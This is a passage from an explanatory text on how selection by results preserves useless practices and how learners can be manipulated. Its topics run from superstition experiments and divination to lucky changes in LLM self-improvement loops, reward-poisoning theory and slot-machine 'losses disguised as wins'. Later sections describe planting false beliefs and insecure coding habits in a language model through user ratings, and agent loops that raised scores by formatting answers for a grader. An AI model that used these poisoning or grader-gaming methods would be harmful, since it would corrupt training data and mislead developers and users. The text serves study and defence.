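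A guard that does nothing leaves the score unchanged, so the loop cannot use the score to identify it for removal. In a separate test, models that could review their choices removed the guard 88% of the time. Accepting a guard only if it had stopped a confirmed violation kept the useless guard out of all 60 loops.

Requiring the score to rise was less reliable. On records that also contained real violations of other rules, two of 60 loops added the castling guard along with two useful guards. The score rose from eight clean games out of 12 to all 12. The useful guards produced the whole improvement, but the loops accepted and kept all three as a group.

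## How useless practices survive selection by results

The guard against castling stayed in the board-game harness because removing it would not have changed the score, so no model had to keep rating it as useful. Any process that tries many variants, keeps those with good results and copies them can preserve a useless practice this way. Examples include natural selection, communities that copy successful people, and programs that edit agents automatically.

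Selection by results works without anyone identifying which practices caused success, but it copies whole sets of practices. If a farmer with good harvests follows ten steps and neighbors copy all ten, the useless steps spread with the useful ones. A useless step that slightly reduces the harvest may matter less than the weather, in which case selection removes it slowly or not at all.

Useless steps can therefore accumulate. Wang and colleagues' loop added the castling guard in about 5% of the rounds that began without it. If that rate stayed constant and the loop never removed anything, the guard would be present after $k$ rounds with probability $1 - 0.95^k$, which is 19% after four rounds and 64% after 20.

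### A superstition passed along a chain

*Behavior and illusions* (Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues, 2018) tested whether copying can preserve a superstition that people would tend to drop on their own. Participants could click a colored rectangle on a screen. Points arrived at irregular times while the rectangle was one color, whatever the person did, and never arrived while it was the other color.

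Ten people worked alone for three sessions of about six and a half minutes. Eight of them clicked less in the third session than in the first, and two stopped completely. The median click rate fell by about a third, and participants' average rating of their control over the points fell from 4.6 to 2.3 out of 10.

The other 28 people worked in four chains. In each chain, a confederate of the researchers went first and clicked only while points were arriving. The first participant watched the confederate for one session and then took over while the second participant watched, and so on through six or eight people. Everyone in the chains clicked, and people later in a chain tended to click faster.

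In two chains, the colors kept their meaning, and 11 of the 12 participants clicked only while points were arriving, just as the confederate had. In the other two, the researchers changed the colors at every replacement, and people clicked during both. These participants clicked more than the people working alone had in their first session. Their ratings of control were not significantly higher, though, so the habit of clicking seems to have spread further than the belief that it gave them control.

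Each person in a chain did only one session, so they had less time than the people working alone to discover that clicking was useless. The groups also differed in session length and instructions, which further limits the comparison. Still, the short stays suggest how a chain can preserve a habit, since each newcomer starts from someone else's example and leaves before learning much. The study can't show whether such a habit would arise without a confederate. Clicking also took almost no effort, so a more demanding habit might have died out.

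### Rain rituals and unreported failures

People hold a rain ritual during a drought, when the weather is worse than usual and will probably improve anyway. If they repeat the ritual until it rains, rain follows every time. Hong, Slingerland and Henrich (2024), in *Magic and Empiricism in Early Chinese Rainmaking*, argue that people in early China treated such rituals as practical techniques, and that such coincidences helped the rituals seem effective. As in the medicine task, an action can seem effective because the outcome that follows it is common anyway.

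Failures also tend to go unreported. In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, Hong and Henrich (2021) built a mathematical model of divination, the practice of predicting the future or finding out hidden facts. They found that people can overestimate how well a method works if they report its failures less often than its successes.

Suppose a diviner guesses the sex of unborn children and is right half the time. People retell every correct guess but only a quarter of the wrong ones. If $q$ is the true success rate and $f$ is the share of failures that people report, the success rate among the stories is

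$$
\frac{q}{q + (1-q)f} = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 80\%
$$

Hearing more stories would only make a listener more certain of the 80% figure. To correct that figure, the listener would have to know how many failures went unreported.

In Hong and Henrich's model, strong prior beliefs and mistaken inferences from other people's behavior can have a similar effect. Someone with little confidence in divination might consult a diviner because it is cheap, and still look like a believer to the neighbors. People in the chains with changing colors clicked more without reporting significantly more control, which hints at how this could happen. None of these mechanisms requires diviners to deceive their clients deliberately, though some may.

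The model shows that such biases are enough to sustain a false belief. It doesn't measure how much each contributed in a real community, and the historical record that could settle this probably omits many failures too.

*Subjective Selection and the Evolution of Complex Culture* (Singh, 2022) argues more broadly that people keep and pass on the practices that seem to them to serve their goals. A healing ritual can seem to work when it doesn't, which rarely happens with a spear because the hunter can see what it does. A ritual that fits local ideas about illness, or that a healer performs impressively, may replace a plainer one with the same recovery rate. Over generations, a useless practice could therefore become more elaborate and convincing without becoming more effective.

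This account explains why rituals can look carefully designed. Its weakness is that one could say almost any surviving practice seemed effective to someone. To test it, researchers would need to measure how effective people think different versions of a practice are, then see whether the more convincing versions spread.

### Improvement without understanding

Selection by results can also produce practices that work well even though their users don't fully understand why. In *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people adjust four weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Participants worked in chains of five. Each person made several attempts, and the next person saw that person's last two settings and the wheel's speed with each.

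The wheels became faster as the chains progressed, but the participants' understanding of what made a wheel fast did not improve. In another version of the experiment, participants could also pass on a written theory. These theories were often incomplete, and they led the next person to try fewer kinds of settings without making the wheels any faster. An explanation can therefore hinder the learner even when the practice passed on with it works.

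Selection by results can work without causal understanding if the results depend mostly on the practice. For example, a wheel's speed depends mostly on where its weights are, so a fast run is good evidence that they are well placed. But rain depends on atmospheric conditions, so rain after a ritual is almost no evidence that the ritual works. When results depend mostly on something other than the practice, learners who copy the most successful people can pick up useless practices from people who were lucky.

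### When a weak association is worth acting on

Some behavior that looks superstitious does more good than harm. In *The Evolution of Superstitious and Superstition-like Behaviour*, Foster and Kokko (2009) worked out when natural selection favors treating one event as a sign of another.

Suppose an animal hears the grass rustle, and a predator follows with probability $p$. Hiding always costs $c$ in lost feeding time. If a predator really is coming, hiding also brings a benefit $b$. Compared with continuing to feed, hiding gains $b - c$ with probability $p$ and loses $c$ with probability $1-p$, for an average of

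$$
p(b-c) - (1-p)c = pb - c
$$

Hiding is therefore worthwhile if $pb > c$, that is, if $p > c/b$. If hiding means losing 1 unit of food and escaping a predator is worth 200 units, the threshold for $p$ is 1/200, or 0.5%.

| Chance that a predator follows the rustle | False alarms | Average gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.8% | −0.6 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 0 |
| 2% | 98% | +3 |
| 20% | 80% | +39 |

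If 2% of the sounds signal real danger, an animal that hides every time does so for nothing 49 times out of 50, yet it still does better than one that ignores the sound. Hiding isn't spurious by the definitions used so far, because its causal contrast is positive on average. But an observer who saw only a few false alarms could easily think it was.

Foster and Kokko also showed how selection can favor responding to an event that never signals anything. Suppose the animal can't tell rustling grass from rustling treetops, which never mean danger, and hears both equally often. The average chance of a predator is then 1%, and hiding from every rustle gains 1 unit on average. Hiding from the treetops is always wasted, but ignoring all rustles would be worse. An animal that could tell them apart would gain 1.5 units per rustle, so learning the difference would be worthwhile if it used less than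 0.5 units per rustle.

The condition can justify acting on a belief without making the belief true. An animal that expected a predator after every rustle would be wrong 98% of the time. The condition doesn't justify a response that has no chance of helping and that the learner could drop separately, because if $p$ is zero, $pb$ is zero however large the benefit. High stakes also make the condition easy to abuse, since someone who imagines an unlimited benefit could use it to defend any ritual.

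The same calculation applies to the export job. Suppose clearing the cache takes one minute of staff time each night and a failed export wastes three hours. Clearing would save time if it prevented more than one failure in 180 nights, so an engineer who doesn't yet know whether it works could reasonably do it while collecting evidence. But clearing prevents no failures, and a company that never checks whether it works will lose about six hours a year.

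Whether human superstitions arose this way is a separate question. The biologist Kevin Abbott, who modeled the problem with Thomas Sherratt, told Inside Science that superstitions seem harmful from an evolutionary perspective because rituals use up energy and opportunities. He suggested that they might still help as placebos or by bringing people together, or that they might be left over from traits that were useful in our ancestors' environment.

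### Lucky changes to agents

Many programs that improve AI agents select by results directly. A language model proposes changes to the agent's prompts, skills or harness. The program tests each changed agent on a set of tasks and keeps the one that scores highest.

Suppose the agent passes 50% of tasks and the model proposes 20 changes that do nothing. The program tests each one on 100 tasks. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 50 + 1.87 × 5 = 59.3%. The table shows how the winner's score depends on the number of changes and tasks.

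| Tasks per test | Best of 5 changes | Best of 20 changes | Best of 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.8% | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| 400 | 52.9% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| 1,600 | 51.5% | 52.3% | 53.1% |

Every change in the table has a true pass rate of 50%. Trying more changes raises the winner's measured pass rate, and using four times as many tasks halves the amount by which that rate exceeds 50%.

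Usually some changes do help. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the changes' true effects, $e$ the standard deviation of the chance error in each score, and $\kappa_K$ the average height of the best of $K$ draws, in standard deviations. On fresh tasks, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

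$$
\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K
$$

If the 20 changes have no effect, $s$ is zero and this gives the 9.3 points mentioned earlier. If $s$ and $e$ are both 5 points, the winner scores on average 13.2 points higher than the average change, of which 6.6 are real and 6.6 are luck.

Even a harmful change can survive selection. Suppose a change lowers the agent's pass rate by 5 percentage points, and the measured effect has a standard error of 5 points. The change will appear to help 16% of the time. In those cases, the loop records an average gain of 2.6 points, although the true pass rate has fallen by 5.

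Hu and Tang tested such loops with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions, and measured the rewrites' true effects on 600 tasks not used in selection. Once a model had replaced its one-sentence starting instruction, only 4–39% of further rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting. The next table shows the results when Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that was already good. The tasks were sorting general questions by type and sorting bank customers' requests.

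| Task | Tasks used for selection | Gain the loop measured | Gain on the 600 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 16 | +12.5 points | −2.2 points |
| General questions | 256 | +5.4 points | +4.3 points |
| Bank requests | 16 | +14.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Bank requests | 256 | +3.3 points | +1.8 points |

These are averages of only four runs, but a larger study Hu and Tang had planned in advance found the same pattern. With 16 tasks, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection tasks than on the others. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

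Agents that carry out long tasks have the same problem. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) retested every version that two methods for improving agents had produced on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It ran each task eight times per version, where the methods had run it once. Scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points in the methods' own tests, but on retesting the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. Round after round, the methods had kept versions that scored well by luck.

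A shortage of good proposals doesn't explain this. In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues collected 100 skills that a model had written and ran each one 16 times on each of ten tasks. The best skill averaged 57.5%, compared with 49.2% for the whole collection, but the best of 100 would score above average by chance even if all the skills were equally good. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the advantage luck could produce. When they chose the best skill for each task separately, the advantage was about 3.3 points larger than luck could explain.

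Selection couldn't find these better skills. In another pool of 100 skills, comparing two skills by a single run of each identified the truly better one 49.7% of the time, no more often than a coin flip. Language-model judges that read the runs did no better.

The loops were good at finding large effects, including some unrelated to ability. On some benchmarks, they had raised scores by 10 to 40 points. Zeng and colleagues took one sentence from each improved agent's instructions and gave it to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, this recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence typically told the agent to write its answers in a format that the grader accepted. When the researchers repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The change in instructions did cause the higher scores, so retesting with the same grader would have confirmed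 the gain. As with Singh's convincing rituals, selection had improved the features that the judge responded to.

### Retesting the winners

A loop can remove lucky changes by retesting them before it builds on them. Each of the 20 worthless changes has only about a 4% chance of scoring 59% or more on 100 new tasks.

*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a promising version of a harness into its archive on weak evidence, then retests it, including on tasks that earlier versions had solved. Only a version that passes can guide later rounds. On 41 new tasks, the final harness raised the success rate by 7.3 points, to 68.3%. That is a difference of three tasks, with one attempt at each, and it reflects the whole system, so it provides little evidence of how much the retesting helped.

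Retesting can also correct the standard that later changes have to meet. After a lucky round, a loop compares new proposals with a score that is too high and may reject real improvements. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the harness again with four new runs after every accepted change. This replaces the lucky score but doesn't remove the change itself. Their loop raised a small model's score from 0.16 to 0.30 on 72 travel-planning tasks that the loop had never used. They calculated that luck in choosing among 10 to 30 candidates would add at most 0.03 on average when each score came from four runs. Selection by results can therefore produce real gains in agents when the improvements are large compared with the noise.

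In *ParetoSaddler* (2026), testing harnesses three times also led to better results on tasks outside the search. But stricter acceptance doesn't always lead to a better agent. Hu and Tang chose a winner on half of the selection tasks and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. With 16 tasks in total, the final instructions were 1.6 points worse on average than those from the ordinary loop, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Splitting the tasks leaves less evidence for each decision, and a strict test can reject real improvements along with lucky ones.

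*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness: a loop gradually learns to fit a test it keeps reusing. Its method limits how much the search learns from each evaluation and sets a statistical limit on false acceptances over the whole run. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements, compared with 0% for this method. The resulting agents performed about as well as those from the best competing methods, so the clearest benefit was knowing which changes had worked.

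## Manipulating the outcomes a learner observes

In reward poisoning, someone alters the outcomes a learner observes, so the learner can compare its actions carefully and still choose the wrong one. Other methods leave the outcomes genuine but control when they arrive, how they are presented, or which of a language model's answers receive praise.

### The attacker's problem

Suppose an agent can export data with tool A, which succeeds 80% of the time, or tool B, which succeeds 50% of the time. An attacker can read any file that tool B handles, and so wants the agent to use tool B. The attacker can alter the log the agent uses to check whether each export succeeded, but large changes might attract attention.

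The causal contrast of tool B against tool A is −0.3, so to make B look better, the attacker has to lower A's recorded average reward by more than 0.3. Lowering it by 0.35, from 0.8 to 0.45, puts it 0.05 below B's. Since each reward is 1 or 0, this means recording about 44% of A's successes as failures. An agent that compares success rates will then choose B, even though it calculates those rates correctly from its log.

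The attacker has to alter the log for as long as the agent keeps trying tool A, but a good learner tries A less and less. The table assumes that the agent uses A only $\sqrt{T}$ times in $T$ exports. It compares this attack with one that leaves A alone and raises B's average reward by 0.35.

| Exports | Exports with tool A | Total change from lowering A | Total change from raising B |
|---|---|---|---|
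| 100 | 10 | 3.5 | 31.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 35 | 3,465 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 350 | 349,650 |

Lowering A's rewards takes an average change of 0.035 per export over the first 100 exports and 0.00035 over a million. Raising B's rewards takes almost 0.35 per export throughout, because the agent soon uses B nearly every time. The attacks that need the least total change therefore alter only the rewards for the alternatives to the target behavior. They need even less if the learner abandons poor options quickly. A smaller margin would reduce each change, but the agent would take longer to tell the tools apart.

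### When an attack can succeed

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, state the problem for any finite number of situations and actions. Let $R$ be the true rewards, $\hat R$ the altered ones and $\pi_\dagger$ the attacker's target policy. The attacker solves

$$
\min_{\hat R}\ \lVert \hat R - R \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\rho(\pi_\dagger) \ge \hat\rho(\pi) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every other policy } \pi
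$$

where $\hat\rho(\pi)$ is the average altered reward per step under policy $\pi$, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin. The choice of $p$ determines how to measure cost: $p = 1$ adds up the changes to all the rewards, while $p = \infty$ counts only the largest change.

With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 59,048 alternatives to the target policy. The researchers proved that the attacker only has to make the target outperform the 20 that differ from it in a single situation. They also proved that the attacker's problem always has a solution if rewards can take any value and the agent keeps returning to every situation under every policy.

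The cost depends on how bad the target policy looks before the attack. Let $A(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$ in situation $s$ for an agent that otherwise follows the target policy. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of its time that this agent spends in $s$ if it always takes $a$ there. The disadvantage that the attacker has to overcome is

$$
\chi(s,a) = \max\left\{0,\ A(s,a) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s,a)}\right\}
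$$

for every action outside the target policy, and zero for the target actions. The cost of the best attack then satisfies

$$
\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert \chi \rVert_\infty \ \le\ \lVert \hat R - R \rVert_p \ \le\ \lVert \chi \rVert_p
$$

The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if what happens next never depends on the current situation or action.

The two export tools involve only one situation, so $\alpha$ and $\mu$ are both 1. Tool A has an advantage of 0.3 over the target, tool B, so with a margin of 0.05, $\chi$ is 0.35. If the attack is measured by its largest single change to a reward, that change must be between 0.175 and 0.35. Lowering A's reward by 0.175 and raising B's by the same amount reaches the lower limit, while lowering only A's reaches the upper one. Splitting the change would suit an attack on an agent that reads a table of rewards once and then plans. Against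 an agent that keeps learning, the attacker would have to change the reward every time the agent used B.

Because of the term $\varepsilon/\mu$, an attack requires larger changes in situations the agent rarely visits. If the agent spends only 5% of its time in a situation, a margin of 0.05 in the agent's overall average requires an extra change of 1 there.

An attacker may also face a limit $\Delta$ on how much it can change any one reward. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case for Q-learning, a method that estimates the return from each action in each situation. Let $g$ be the largest gap in true expected return, over all situations, between the best action and the best one the attacker would accept. With a discount factor $\gamma$,

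$$
\text{the attack fails if } \Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2} \quad \text{and can succeed if } \Delta > \frac{(1+\gamma)\,g}{2}
$$

For the two tools, $g$ is 0.3. If the agent ignores future rewards ($\gamma = 0$), both thresholds are 0.15. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the agent is safe below 0.015 and open to attack above 0.285, and the theorems don't settle the range in between. Steadily lowering A and raising B by just over 0.15 each would still work here, so the safety threshold of 0.015 is much lower than this simple case requires.

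### Targets that rewards alone cannot reach

Many learners would reject a reward outside a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker who changes only the rewards of non-target actions cannot make such a learner adopt certain target policies.

For example, an agent first goes left or right, then presses a red or a blue button. The attacker wants it to go left, and to press red on either side. Going in either direction earns 0.1. Pressing red earns 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right.

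| Route | Reward for moving | Reward for pressing red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (the target) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Right, with the lowest allowed reward for moving | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right, if rewards could be negative | −0.75 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

The attacker would need a reward below zero to make the right-hand route look worse. Pressing red is itself a target action, so the attacker has ruled out changing the 0.9.

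The theorem depends heavily on that restriction. Rangi and colleagues justify it on the grounds that an attacker would need many changes to alter rewards that the learner collects nearly every time. In the example, however, an agent that had learned to go left would seldom press red on the right, so an attacker could lower that reward with few changes. The theorem therefore gives less protection than its wording might suggest.

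Rangi and colleagues also showed that an attacker who can replace both the agent's actions and its rewards can impose any target policy, even when rewards are bounded. The total amount of manipulation then grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, as it does when the attacker changes only rewards and they are unbounded.

### Which linear problems an attacker can poison

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which problems in one large class, linear problems, can be attacked with little tampering. In these problems, the expected reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation and action, $r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta$, and the probabilities of the next situation have a similar linear form. The paper defines a problem as attackable if an attacker can make any learner whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero follow the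 target policy in nearly all episodes, while the total amount of reward tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

The test is to look for false weights $\theta^\dagger$ that give the target policy the largest possible margin $\varepsilon$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon^* = \max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad & Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi_\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every other action } a \\
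& \phi(s,\pi_\dagger(s))^\top \theta^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi_\dagger(s))^\top \theta \\
& \lVert \theta^\dagger \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{d}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $Q_{\theta^\dagger}$ is the expected return under the false weights, and $d$ is the number of features. In a task with several steps, each step has its own weights. The second line keeps the rewards for target actions unchanged, so the attacker does not have to intervene when the learner takes those actions. The first two conditions apply only to situations that the target policy visits. The problem is attackable if and only if $\varepsilon^* > 0$. Otherwise, against at least one standard learner, the attacker's total manipulation must grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

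Whether an attacker can make the learner prefer export tool B with little tampering depends on how the learner estimates success. If it keeps a separate estimate for each tool, the attacker can lower A's and leave B's alone, so $\varepsilon^*$ is positive. The result changes if the learner assumes that success is proportional to one feature, the share of the file that a tool checks. This share is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, and the true weight is 1. Keeping B's reward at 0.5 fixes the weight at 1, which fixes A's reward at 0.8. The best margin is then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the attack cannot succeed with little tampering. False failures of A would lower the learner's estimates for both tools, and A would stay ahead for any positive weight.

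The structure of a task can thus make a learner resistant to poisoning, even if the learner has not been specially hardened. The task must actually have that structure, because a learner that wrongly assumes a single feature will make mistakes even without an attacker. In experiments on standard reinforcement learning tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues first had a network learn linear features. Attacks were markedly harder in the cases that their test classed as robust, but the theorem applies to the linear approximation and does not guarantee robustness in the original environment.

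### Attacking without knowing the environment

The attacks that need the least tampering require knowledge of the true rewards and the effects of every action, which an outsider rarely has. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a seller who uses fake purchases and reviews to rise in a shop's rankings without knowing the ranking algorithm.

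One attack targets a series of learners that all face the same task. The attacker uses the first learners to find out how the environment works, then poisons the rewards of the rest. The attack requires no prior knowledge, provided the learners are efficient. With suitable settings, it performs not much worse than the best attack with full knowledge. But it requires control over the rewards of many learners, which a fake reviewer does not have.

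An attacker who can see the learner's current estimates can save time. Without them, an attacker who alters rewards by a fixed rule has to wait until the agent's random exploration reaches every situation, which can take a number of steps exponential in the number of situations. Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who uses the estimates can guide a Q-learning agent to the targeted situations one by one, which takes only a polynomial number of steps under mild conditions. The attack works this quickly only if there are few targeted situations, and it may require larger changes to individual rewards.

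### Games built to deceive

A designer can also mislead a learner with genuine rewards. Suppose one corridor in a game has a few coins near the entrance and another has many more at its far end. An agent that explores at random will find the nearby coins first. If it then settles on that corridor, it will rarely see the evidence that would change its policy.

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, tested A2C, then a widely used learning algorithm, on four games designed to be deceptive, and several reliably deceived it. Agents that planned by searching through possible moves also failed, but in different ways. A deception therefore exploits a particular method of learning or planning, and a game that traps one kind of agent may be easy for another. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested only one learning algorithm and today's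 agents learn very differently.

### Reward schedules that steer people

Researchers have also tried to steer people by controlling when rewards are available. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to find the best way to do this. A participant makes 100 choices between two options and learns after each one whether it earned a reward. Competitors decide which trials carry rewards, but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option. They try to make participants choose a target option as often as possible.

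Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein simulated participants who learned by Q-learning.

| Reward schedule | Choices of the target |
|---|---|
| Target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% |
| Fixed schedule, optimized for this learner | 64% |
| Schedule that adapts to each choice, optimized for this learner | 70% |
| Fixed schedule, optimized for a different learner | 53% |
| Adaptive schedule, optimized for a different learner | 52% |

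Schedules optimized using the wrong model of the learner did worse than the simple schedule and barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's choices without assuming a learning rule, using data from 484 people who had done the task under other schedules. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network to steer the first toward the target. When the second network set the rewards for 157 new participants recruited online, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated people.

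In simulations, the steering network made the target's rewards available when the person would probably choose the target, and the other option's rewards available when the person would probably miss them. Each option still carried 25 rewards, but people saw more of the target's. Dezfouli and colleagues also steered people in two other tasks, one about withholding a response and one about exchanging money. In the exchange game, they trained one version to bring about a fair outcome, which shows that the method can also serve harmless goals.

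*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the competition's winning entry, which its authors based on the idea that people are drawn to regularity. Rewards for the target followed a simple pattern that continued only while the person kept choosing the target. The entry used no mathematical model of learning. The organizers recruited 3,521 people online for the whole competition and paid them one cent per reward.

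The 262 people assigned to this algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time. The average was 1.16 standard deviations above an even split (Cohen's d), a large effect. Two slightly different versions produced 70.4% and 69.2%, and both beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points. This is close to the result of Dezfouli and colleagues, but the two studies used different participants, so comparing them doesn't establish which approach is better.

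Participants who gave in to the steering earned fewer rewards. The average under the winning algorithm was about 25 rewards, no more than someone choosing at random would expect. Participants who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28, compared with 24.6 for the others.

It is less clear that regularity caused the effect. The algorithm also hid many of the other option's rewards, so about three quarters of the rewards participants found came from the target. Participants' choices of the target were also rewarded more often than their choices of the other option. A learner that ignored patterns and only compared success rates could therefore also have come to prefer the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the appeal of prediction from other explanations, such as a feeling of control or a dislike of risk. A useful control would be a schedule that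 hid the same rewards but gave the target's rewards in no particular pattern.

### Losses presented as wins

Slot machines can mislead players about an outcome even though the screen shows the exact amount. On a machine with many lines, a player may bet $2 and win back 50 cents. The player has lost $1.50, but the machine plays winning sounds and flashing graphics. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

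Suppose that in 100 two-dollar spins on a slot machine, ten pay more than the bet and 20 pay back 50 cents. If the machine played a celebration for all 30 payouts, a player who counted each celebration as a win would remember three times the real number of wins. The odds and the amount of money lost would be the same.

Experiments that changed only the sound support this account. In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, participants played for real money with and without sound. They tended to overestimate how often they had won, and the sounds increased the overestimate. Most also preferred the game with winning sounds.

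Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, reversed the signal by playing a negative sound after both disguised and ordinary losses. They measured how long players paused before the next spin, since pauses differ after wins and losses. With the negative sound, pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses. Players also gave lower estimates of their wins, but only under some conditions. Because the payouts followed the same rules with either sound, this is good evidence that presentation itself affects how players register an outcome.

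In *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, Graydon, Stange and Dixon (2018) tested whether disguised losses change which games people choose to play. They gave 32 students with slot-machine experience 100 spins to divide among four games. Two games returned 115% of the money bet and two returned 85%, and one game in each pair included disguised losses. This design separates the effect of the disguise from the effect of the payout. The paper reports that disguised losses influenced which games the students chose, but a sample of 32 allows only a rough estimate of how much.

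### Ratings that plant a behavior

Chatbot users often rate the answers they receive, and some companies train their models on these ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training with "Love" reactions to Meta's AI chatbot. The researchers used these reactions to build a reward model, a network that predicts how likely an answer is to receive one. They did no major filtering and kept adversarial examples in the data.

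Users gave this reaction to only about 0.1% of messages, so a million messages would produce about 1,000 reactions. A group adding 100 more would supply 9% of the total. But the training also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which might counteract a planted behavior.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could plant a behavior in a language model using only prompts and ratings, without writing the model's answers or changing its training data directly. Because the model's answers vary randomly, the user can draw out both wanted and unwanted ones, then rate them so that training favors the wanted ones.

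The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model. In the main experiments, they mixed 200 planted examples with 1,800 ordinary ones. They then tested the trained model on new questions without the attacker's instructions.

Given two statements about an invented animal, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterward, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an ordinary check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

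The false claims rarely appeared when the model answered in its own words. Even 2,000 planted examples out of 5,000 had no effect on its open-ended answers about the animal or the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000, 16% of answers contained the planted claim. A forced-choice test can therefore greatly overstate how often a model repeats a false claim in its ordinary answers.

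Insecure code was easier to plant. After training, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended programming answers. In the forced choice, it preferred the insecure version 53% of the time, which is close to chance, so the open-ended result is the stronger evidence. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model toward something it already knows how to do is easier than overturning its knowledge. The experiments with random rewards also mostly strengthened behavior the models could already produce.

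Adding more honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 planted examples about financial news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time. Random rating errors tend to cancel out, but the planted examples all push the model in the same direction, and ordinary ratings do little to counteract them because they concern other subjects.

The attack may depend heavily on the training method. The main results used KTO, which learns from individual positive and negative ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the planted choice appeared only 11% of the time in the forced-choice test and 5% of the time in open-ended answers. These effects are much smaller than those with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. GPT-5 produced the answer the attacker wanted 43% of the time when given the attack's prompts. However, the researchers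 trained only small open models on the ratings, and a commercial service might discard suspicious ratings. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) works on guarantees for reward models that learn from poisoned ratings.

Users can also give harmful feedback without intending to change the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user responded positively after jailbreaking the model, or getting it to break its safety rules. A training system that counted this response as ordinary approval would reinforce the rule-breaking.

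### What each manipulator must know and control

| Method | What the manipulator controls | What the manipulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest reward poisoning | Rewards for actions outside the target policy | True rewards and the effects of actions |
| Reward poisoning without prior knowledge | Rewards of many learners in turn | That the learners are efficient |
| Deceptive game | The layout and the true rewards | How the agent explores or plans |
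| Engineered reward schedule | When a fixed number of rewards is available | How people respond to rewards, from data or a good guess |
| Disguised losses | Sounds and graphics | That players respond to the celebration |
| Planted ratings | The user's own prompts and ratings | That the company trains on ratings, and what others will ask |

A manipulator with less control over rewards needs a better understanding of the learner. One who can change rewards freely can manipulate any learner that abandons whichever option looks worse. In the simulated choice task, where the manipulator had to assign 25 rewards to each option, using the wrong model of the learner removed nearly all of the effect.

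The methods also differ in whether checking reported outcomes against actual ones would expose them. Comparing the log with the exported files would expose tool A's false failures, and comparing a player's balance before and after a spin would expose a disguised loss. This kind of check would not expose an engineered schedule, because every reward in it is real, or the planted ratings, because a user really gave each one to an answer the model wrote.

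## Manipulating the experiences a learner reasons from

A deceiver can lead a learner to a false general rule without changing any reported outcome, by choosing which cases the learner sees or what story comes with them. Checking each reported outcome against the real one doesn't help, because every report is true.

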